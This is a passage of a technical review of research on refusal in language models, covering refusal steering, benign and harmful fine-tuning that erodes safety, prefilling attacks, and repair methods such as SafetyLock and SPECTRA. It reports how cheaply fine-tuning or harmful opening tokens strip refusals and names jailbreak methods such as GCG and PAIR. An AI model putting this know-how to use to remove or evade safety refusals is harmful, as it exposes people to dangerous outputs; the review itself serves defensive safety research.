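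AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' ability and stopped most attacks, but its success against them varied. On Llama, requests written in cipher still succeeded 37% of the time. None of the models had more than nine billion weights, and the researchers say they do not know how well the method works on larger models or on models that reason at length.

How well refusal steering works also depends on the model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), researchers added a refusal-inducing direction while models read jailbreaks that had not been used to find it. This worked cleanly on two Qwen3 models, but a Gemma model refused only about 34% of the jailbreaks. The researchers think better tuning for each model might help. They counted refusals by their opening phrases.

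### Jailbreaks the steering has not met

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with varying numbers of jailbreak families and tested it on six. After training on one family, the StrongREJECT score was 0.09 on that family and averaged 0.32 on the other five. Adding a second family to the training cut that family's score from 0.36 to 0.02, but the remaining four still averaged 0.29. With all six included, no score exceeded 0.09. Because the steering carried over poorly to attacks outside its training data, AlphaSteer's low attack rates probably overstate its protection against new jailbreaks.

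Chen and colleagues' own method uses no jailbreak prompts in training. It starts from activations on harmful requests that the model refuses, then searches for directions that would push them into a state where the model complies. A small neural network learns to push these simulated activations back toward refusal and leave harmless ones alone. The two steps alternate, so each new search targets activations that the current steering handles badly. On three models and six families of real jailbreaks, attack success rates were mostly below 5%.

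The adversary in that training adapts, but it changes activations directly. Someone with access only to the prompt has to find words that produce the right activations, which is harder, though they can keep trying. Most tests of refusal steering don't include an attacker who keeps revising prompts to get past it. Lee and colleagues' main tests used no jailbreaks, and Sheng and colleagues do not describe attackers adjusting to the steering in their main experiments. The jailbreaks in the activation-consistency experiment were fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues optimised an attack against the steering on Mistral 7B, but one model of that size is too little evidence of how well refusal steering holds up in general.

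### When steering for something else weakens refusal

Hosts also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their tone or personality. They can build a vector for a trait by averaging the difference between the model's activations when it gives an answer showing the trait and when it gives the opposite answer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. With plainly worded harmful requests, the vectors typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates added, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

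A vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better than the name of its trait did. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. The researchers measured the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Under one of the templates, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Vectors pointing toward refusal also made models refuse more harmless requests.

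To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues subtracted from each trait vector the part that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5 14B under the same template, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The overlap predicts the effect very well but causes only a modest part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other directions involved in safety, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

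Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used training to look for the missing part. Their method, constrained ablation for safe steering, shares the acronym CAST with conditional activation steering, but it repairs trait vectors and has no switch. It learns a single direction to remove from the trait vector so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. The edited vector must still produce its trait and must not increase refusals of harmless prompts.

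They tested three traits under seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with jailbreaks. These are the average attack success rates, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Trait vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Trait vector without its overlap with the refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Trait vector after constrained ablation | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

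Attack success for a single combination of trait and jailbreak can be well above the average. On Llama, the worst combination raised it to 51.2%, and constrained ablation reduced the worst case to 8.3%. The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Over-refusal hardly changed on ordinary instructions, and on XSTest it was at most about four points higher than with the original vectors.

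The two Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, because the training rewards any increase in refusal that the constraints permit. Some of the improvement is therefore extra refusal rather than repair. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on refusals of harmless requests increased them by 13 points, and dropping both constraints increased them by 50. Li and Kasneci chose the three traits that steering affects most strongly in their main tests, so weaker vectors may do less harm.

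Constrained ablation also worked against three jailbreak methods that were absent from the training. Li and Kasneci call these methods adaptive, but they do not say whether they ran them afresh against each steered model or reused the same prompts. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes its attacks more clearly. The attackers cannot see the steering, but they can query the steered model and revise their prompts based on its replies, which is realistic for an adversary limited to prompts. Steering a model to be more compliant or to answer in a fixed data format made it easier to jailbreak. A host that adds a vector for a harmless purpose should therefore repeat its jailbreak tests with the vector switched on.

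### How many dimensions refusal needs

The failure of simple subtraction suggests that one direction doesn't capture everything about refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues argued this in 2025 and found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to refusals over missing ability or unclear requests. Yet steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core that the directions share, with additional components that affect the style of the refusal.

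Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Adding those directions must produce the behaviour, removing them must suppress it, and further directions must bring little improvement. Only coherent replies count as successful control. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three mathematical methods to find the directions.

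For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough and adding more helped little, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. But different methods found different directions, and several worked about equally well on their own. This fits the earlier findings, because a model can have many directions that control refusal even though a host needs only one. Having many such directions may also explain why subtracting one standard direction from a trait vector has so little effect, since the vector can still overlap with the others.

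Li and Kasneci's results support the same conclusion. When they removed two learned directions from a trait vector instead of one, attack success fell slightly further, but the vector lost more than half of its intended effect.

Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to control. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, and derived directions by comparing refusing and helpful replies. Even five directions did not control these refusals reliably. Removing them left Llama's refusals mostly in place and damaged Qwen's text. Directions taken from safety refusals also had little effect on these general refusals.

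The study tested only two small models, with 50 prompts per test, so the numbers of dimensions it reports may not hold for larger models. The result is mildly encouraging for a host that wants more safety refusals, because a single vector can be enough and the harder problem is deciding when to add it. It is less encouraging for a deployer enforcing a rule such as "no legal advice". Lee and colleagues did induce refusals by subject with a single refusal vector, but a direction derived only from harmful and harmless prompts may not control refusals unrelated to harm.

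## Why does fine-tuning weaken refusals, even on harmless data?

Safety fine-tuning stores refusals in a model's weights, and any later training changes those weights, whatever the data is about. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little training can undo these refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, using harmful examples in some runs and ordinary ones in others.

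They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5. The table gives that rate, in per cent, before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
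| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama on ten harmful examples took only five updates to the weights.

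The Alpaca and Dolly datasets pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. Training on them weakened refusals less than training on the harmful examples did, but a customer would have no reason to expect any weakening. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than most. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some subjects less thoroughly than others.

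### Newer models give mixed results

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. The table shows attack success on 330 harmful instructions and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both in per cent.

| Model and training | Attack success: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
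|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

When fine-tuning updated all the weights, 100 harmless examples removed most refusals from both models. The Llama result needs some caution because the model's MMLU score fell by a fifth, about twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues' capability floor allows on a related test. After 5,000 examples, Llama's score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell by only 6% after 100 examples, so its result is better evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its abilities.

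In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no damage to safety from ordinary data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA, its average harm score went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale of 1 to 5. That agrees with Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on the same model with 100 examples. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did.

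All these models are small by 2026 standards. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether frontier models are as fragile.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the damage. More than one may be right, but they make different predictions:

| Proposed reason for losing refusals | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The training settings are too aggressive | Gentler training preserves refusals |
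| The training examples conflict with the safety training | Examples without such conflict are safe to use |
| Training overwrites a few crucial weights | Freezing those weights preserves refusals |
| Refusal depends on the first few words of the reply | Making the reply start with a refusal restores it |
| Training breaks the link between detecting harm and refusing | The model can still detect harm after it stops refusing |

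*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another explanation, called elasticity. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so a model that is trained further may spring back toward its pretrained behaviour. This does not seem to happen after all further training. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs with 100 examples, refusals weakened in versions of the models that the researchers had given extra safety training, but became slightly more frequent in the two standard models.

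### Training settings

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca generally weakened refusals more with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger. More passes through the data did not necessarily weaken them further.

With 100 examples, LoRA prevented any loss of refusals in Guo and colleagues' two standard models and most of the loss in the versions with extra safety training. Among those versions, a Llama model fared worst. Its attack success rose from 0% to 24.5%, compared with 85.7% when all the weights were trained. LoRA was less protective with 5,000 examples. The standard Llama's attack success reached 44.8%, even though its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Gentle training can therefore delay the loss of refusals without preventing it. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size from the full runs, so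 we can't tell how much of the protection came from LoRA's restriction on the weights.

Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. With 100 examples, it reduced attack success from 63.6% to 32.7% on Qwen, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% on Llama.

### Conflict with the safety training

Fine-tuning data might weaken refusals because it differs too much from the safety data. If it contains no refusals, nothing in the training reinforces them, and the model may gradually lose them. Refusals might also weaken because some harmless examples are too similar to harmful ones. The two can produce similar activations or call for similar changes to the weights, so learning to answer the harmless examples can make the model more likely to answer the harmful ones.

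To test whether similarity causes the damage, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by how much they were expected to conflict with safety. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 examples with the least expected conflict. Attack success was 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% after training on 100 random examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of six comparisons but still removed most of the refusals, so conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

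The topic of the fine-tuning data poorly predicts how much it weakens refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model on 300 harmful examples at a time and tested whether it still refused to write malicious code. General harmful examples weakened refusals more than harmful examples about code did, and raised attack success to 92–98% on three benchmarks.

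Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals much more when the model represents that data similarly to harmful requests. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used harmless spoken questions to fine-tune three models that accept speech. Fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the questions whose internal representations were closest to those of harmful requests raised attack success from 4.6% to 58.1%, while a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. The closest questions looked innocent to a person, and one was about when the polio vaccine was developed.

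Results from the other two models make this look less like a general rule. Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on a random quarter of the examples reduced its safety about as much as using the quarter closest to harmful requests. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in most tests even when fine-tuned on the examples furthest from harmful requests.

### A few crucial weights

*LoX* (2025) proposes that safety training makes its important changes along a small number of directions in each weight matrix, and that later training cancels them. To look for this, the researchers subtract the original weights from the safety-trained ones:

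$$\Delta W_{\text{align}} = W_{\text{align}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

They break this difference into components ranked by size and call the space spanned by the top few the safety subspace. Then they measure how strongly the weights reflect the safety training in that subspace before fine-tuning ($R_{\text{align}}$) and after it ($R_{\text{ft}}$). If $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ were 0.6, for example, fine-tuning would have reduced this measure by 40%.

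Freezing the weights that refusal depends on does not reliably keep a model safe during fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier lines of work that identified such weights and found that freezing them did not keep models safe. Refusal can fail even when these weights stay the same, because training can change the activations that reach them or what later layers do with their output. The paper also cites a study which found that random changes of limited size left safety intact while fine-tuning did not, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

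Guo and colleagues offer a weaker version of the idea, in which refusal is unusually sensitive to a few directions in the weights. For each harmful prompt, they took the gradient $g_i$ of the log probability of a refusal, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect it. They combined the gradients for each block of weights into a matrix:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures how sensitive refusals are to a change in the most sensitive direction. Across the model, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one matrix of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers.

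Some of that rise comes from how sensitivity is measured. The gradient of the refusal's log probability is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse, and it tends to grow as refusals become unlikely. A model that has stopped refusing should therefore look more sensitive, whatever the cause. The pattern across layers is more informative. Sensitivity rose in the last layers while it continued to fall in the middle layers.

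### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Base models are trained on human writing, in which a refusal usually follows such an opening.

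They also compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful reply. The two differed sharply at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Starting a safety-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised attack success from near zero to over 50%. *ShallowDefend* still describes current models this way.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond how to open its reply. The example replies that people write rarely start with bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon opens nearly all replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely produces a bad opening from which it could learn to recover.

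This could explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For each token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, and a typical later word in the harmful answer 0.5. The losses are 6.9 and 0.7, so training pushes much harder on the opening. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the early tokens had the largest losses, and the model's predictions for them changed the most. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates and to 87.9% after six.

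The argument is less direct for harmless data, because the model was usually already willing to answer, so its opening needs less correction. If the theory is right, restoring the opening should still restore the refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra safety training. Harmless fine-tuning had raised attack success to 59.6% on the version trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples and to 85.7% on the version trained with 256. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut these rates to 2.1% and 34.9%.

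Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to do deeper damage. Tian and colleagues trained a coding model on harmful code examples, then examined 32 requests that it was at least 90% likely to begin by refusing. In 22 cases, the reply began with a refusal but then provided harmful content. A change in the opening words can't account for these replies, so the first-words explanation is incomplete, at least for harmful training.

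### Learning to answer what the model once refused

Some harmless data does train a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training can tie refusals to innocent features of harmful requests as well as to the harmful ones. A model may then refuse a harmless question that shares those innocent features. If a customer trains the model to answer such questions, it could learn to accept only those questions, or it could become less likely to refuse requests in general.

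Wang and colleagues found that the second outcome depends on two conditions. The training must require a large change from refusing to answering, and the model must be unable to make that change by learning a narrow surface feature of the training requests. When either condition was missing, little of the change spread to harmful requests. When both held, Llama 3.1 8B's average harm score on one benchmark rose to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.6 after training on openly harmful answers.

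This helps explain why ordinary Alpaca data had so little effect in their tests, since the models already answered nearly all of its prompts. Reducing refusals is also a common reason for fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a model to stop refusing questions about drug doses is making this kind of change, and would be wise to retest the model on harmful requests from unrelated subjects.

### Detecting harm without refusing

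Guo and colleagues favour the view that fine-tuned models answer harmful requests despite recognising them as harmful, rather than because they fail to recognise them. In their account, pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, safety training connects those representations to refusals, and harmless fine-tuning disrupts that connection near the output.

They looked for the lost connection by converting the activations after each layer into next-token scores, as if the model stopped computing there. In the late layers of the safety-trained Llama, the scores for refusal words overtook those for words that begin an answer. After training on 100 harmless examples, the scores for refusal words still rose in those layers, but the scores for words that begin an answer rose earlier and went higher.

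The researchers then copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Almost no computation happens between the final layer and the choice of word, so this copy would have restored the preference wherever the damage had occurred. Copies at earlier layers restored less, which fits damage in the late layers, but each copy changed the activation of only one token in the prompt.

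Tian and colleagues tested detection more directly. They trained three models on harmful examples until the models answered about 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one benchmark. Then they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the models' activations. In the late layers of all three models, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 97% of the time (an AUC above 0.97).

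The models still contained the information needed to separate the two kinds of request. But the researchers trained a new probe for each model, and a new probe could succeed even if the information had changed form or the model no longer used it. A stricter test would apply the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harm can be read from models even deep into a harmful reply. The signal is strongest when the program inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

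The audio study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. An audio model has an encoder that turns sound into vectors for a language model to process. Roh and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only the language models, so the vectors for a given recording stayed the same. They measured activations along each model's original refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average activation along that direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to 8 in the run that raised attack success to 32%.

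They conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. However, they did not probe for detection, and a frozen encoder doesn't guarantee it, because recognising a harmful request may depend largely on the language model. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable, because it comes from comparing 519 refused requests with the only one that the model answered.

Roh and colleagues say that text models, unlike their audio models, lose detection and refusal together, but Tian and colleagues' probes of text models suggest that they don't. Even in the audio study, whether models were trained on speech or text had no consistent effect. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken questions raised attack success from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts raised attack success more than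 the speech did.

### Why lost refusals can come back

If a model can still detect harm, restoring its refusals should take much less training than teaching it about harm from scratch. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples reduced attack success to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. The repair mostly preserved general abilities, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

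An instruction may be enough to restore refusals without any retraining. For each of three audio models, Roh and colleagues took a version that fine-tuning had made much less safe and added a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. Attack success on one benchmark fell from 65.6%, 24.4% and 30.1% to below 1% for all three. This is consistent with the models still being able to identify harmful requests, but a blunt safety prompt can also make a model refuse more requests of every kind, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with text models.

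Restoring refusals by supplying their opening words is weaker evidence that a model kept its safety knowledge than Guo and colleagues suggest. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no such knowledge, so the model must still have its own. But the same method worked on Qi and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training. The phrase also pushes the model to refuse any request, so the result doesn't show whether the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

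Quick retraining would be more convincing evidence if the same test were run on a base model. If ten examples also taught a base model to refuse reliably, the fast recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. The repair also may not last. Guo and colleagues' version of Llama, trained with 256 extra safety examples, initially had an attack success rate of 0%, but fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples removed most of its refusals.

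## Does a refusal direction from the original model still work in its fine-tuned variants?

Fine-tuned models often still seem able to detect harmful requests that they no longer refuse, so a host might restore refusals by steering. This would take the least computation if the host could compute a refusal direction once, from the original model, and use it in every variant that customers train. Reusing the direction works only if it affects the variants roughly as it affected the original.

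### What fine-tuning can change

Suppose a host saves a refusal direction as a file of 4,096 numbers, and a hospital then fine-tunes the model on medical notes. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the saved direction. With the new weights, the same request may produce a different activation, and the layers after the steered one may respond differently when the program adds the direction.

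Suppose the original model refuses whenever an activation scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and steering adds 2.5 to the score. If fine-tuning lowers a harmful request's score from 5 to 1, steering raises it to 3.5 and the model refuses again. If fine-tuning lowers the score to 0, the same steering raises it only to 2.5 and the model answers. Even 3.5 could be too low if the fine-tuned model's later layers produce a refusal only at 4 or above. The drop in score can be large, as it was in one of Roh and colleagues' audio models.

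### One set of directions for many variants

*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SafetyLock, a method that takes directions from the original model and applies them to any number of its variants. It steers individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so the researchers first had to choose which ones to steer.

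They ran the original model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question and recorded what each head produced. For each head, they trained a simple classifier on 60% of the data to tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones, and tested it on the other 40%. They kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 24 in the 8B model and 48 in the 70B model. Each of these heads gets its own direction:

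$$\theta = \frac{1}{Nr}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(x^{\text{safe}}_{i,j} - x^{\text{unsafe}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $x_{i,j}$ is the head's activation at one of the last $r$ tokens of an answer. Like the usual refusal direction, $\theta$ is a difference between two averages, but it compares safe and unsafe answers instead of harmful and harmless requests.

A host can apply the directions while the model runs by adding $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each chosen head's output at every token. Here $\sigma$ reflects how much the activations normally vary along the direction $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which the host can change at any time. The host can instead write the same addition into the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input. This baked-in edit takes less than 0.01 seconds per variant, while finding the directions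 takes 2 to 10 minutes, once per original model. Both methods apply the same addition to every request, so SafetyLock is unconditional steering confined to a few heads.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on openly harmful examples, on ten innocent-looking examples that shift the model's identity, or on 50,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. They tested the variants on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harm, without and with SafetyLock.

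| Model | Openly harmful data | Identity-shifting data | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 → 3.3 | 53.3 → 1.2 | 54.2 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.8 → 3.6 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 30.6 → 5.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 85.5 → 1.5 | 92.1 → 0.0 | 49.1 → 5.2 |

The 0.03% is probably a mistake, since one harmful reply in 330 would already be 0.3%. The rate also leaves out less harmful replies. Mistral's rate after harmful training was only 1.5%, but its average harm score was still 2.28 out of 5, and phrase matching on a different benchmark, AdvBench, counted 16.9% of attacks as successful. SafetyLock still worked when the harmful training set grew to 10,000 examples, cutting the 8B model's attack success on AdvBench from 62.3% to 3.5%.

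The researchers also compared SafetyLock with retraining and with a prompt reminding the model to behave safely. On the 8B model, the reminder left an average harm score of 1.82 and an AdvBench attack success rate of 19.8%, compared with 1.04 and 0.2% for SafetyLock. Retraining matched SafetyLock's harm score, with preference training reaching 1.04 in about two hours and ordinary safety fine-tuning reaching 1.03 in 13 minutes. So a host with one damaged variant would lose little by retraining it. But retraining 10,000 variants at 13 minutes each would take about 90 days of computing, while SafetyLock would edit them all in under two minutes.

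A customer who has weakened a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning can still write adversarial prompts for it, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the two together. They used four published methods of producing such prompts against a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Prompt attack | No protection | Safety reminder | SafetyLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 84 | 66 | 4 |
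| DeepInception | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| GCG | 74 | 32 | 10 |
| PAIR | 70 | 56 | 14 |

A filter that rejects improbable-looking text stopped GCG completely but had no effect on the other three attacks. SafetyLock was the only protection in the comparison that worked against all four.

The protection seemed to interfere little with ordinary requests. The protected model gave normal answers to 98.1% of 500 Alpaca instructions, compared with 99.4% for the unprotected one. But Alpaca instructions are mostly everyday tasks, so they are a poor test of whether a model has started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

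### Writing the direction into the variant's weights

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, an edit that has a stronger effect on harmful requests than on harmless ones. SPECTRA changes matrices that write into the residual stream. For an input $x$, one such matrix $W$ in the variant writes $h = Wx$.

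The researchers run harmful prompts through the variant, collect what $W$ writes, and find the main directions in which these outputs lie. They then build a projection, $\Pi$, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along those directions and deletes the rest. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal direction as a column of numbers, $r^{\top}$ is the same direction as a row, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and replacing $Wx$ with $h$ gives

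$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W x = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

The part in brackets is a single number that measures how much of the refusal direction is in the part of $h$ that $\Pi$ keeps. The edit therefore adds a multiple of $r$, as activation steering does, but the multiple depends on the request. The host needs no separate check for harmful requests and no extra code when the model runs.

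For example, suppose $h$ has only two numbers, $r$ is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Original output $h$ | (5, 1) | (0.5, 4) |
| After projection, $\Pi h$ | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Refusal signal, $r^{\top}\Pi h$ | 4 | 0.4 |
| Amount added | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.16, 0.12) |
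| Edited output | (6.6, 2.2) | (0.66, 4.12) |

The edit pushes the harmful request toward refusal ten times as hard as the harmless one. Without $\Pi$, the signal would be 4.6 for the harmful request and 2.8 for the harmless one, so the edit would push the harmless request about 60% as hard.

The formula also implies that the edit can only amplify whatever refusal signal the variant still produces. It doesn't push a harmful request toward refusal if the request produces no signal, and it moves a request with a negative signal further from refusal. SafetyLock's constant addition doesn't have this problem, but it pushes harmless requests just as hard as harmful ones. The real $\Pi$ was also less selective than the one in the example. For the medical version of Llama 2 7B, it kept 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions.

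### Which model should supply the direction?

A host could also compute a refusal direction from the variant itself, which might fit better. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two directions on the medical Llama 2 model. They left out $\Pi$ so that only the direction and the layer differed between runs. Their search picked layer 14 as best for refusal in the original model and layer 13 in the variant, so they tried each direction at both layers.

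Adversarial suffixes are strings of text that a program optimises using the model's weights and appends to harmful requests. Without steering, these suffixes succeeded 31% of the time.

| Direction | Steering at the variant's layer | Steering at the original's layer |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 4 | 20 |
| From the variant | 25 | 27 |
| Variant's minus original's | 4 | 18 |

The original model's direction worked far better than the variant's own, but only when the researchers applied it at the variant's layer. Subtracting one direction from the other worked equally well against suffixes, but made the model answer more often in two easier tests. The evidence comes from a single variant, and a change from 20% to 4% between neighbouring layers suggests that the result is sensitive to small choices.

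The researchers then looked for the reason and found that harmful and harmless requests lay closer together along both directions in the variant than in the original. For harmful requests, the output of the matrices at the steered layer was also about a quarter smaller along each direction. Almost all of that drop came from the activations reaching the matrices rather than from changes to the matrices themselves, which means the earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal.

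Both directions had weakened about equally, so weakening can't explain why the original's worked better. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference to how selectively the edit acts at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's reply. An edit there along the original's direction would affect harmful requests much more than harmless ones, while an edit along the variant's direction would affect both almost equally. But their search had taken the original's direction from that last token and the variant's from four tokens earlier. A direction taken from the variant's last token might have worked better, so the difference may be due more to the choice of token than to the choice of model.

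The full method, with $\Pi$ restored, gave mixed results on five public variants. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit, and the last shows the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless instructions.

| Variant | Adversarial suffixes | Harmful requests in the variant's own field | Harmless instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
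| Llama 2 7B, medical | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medical | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

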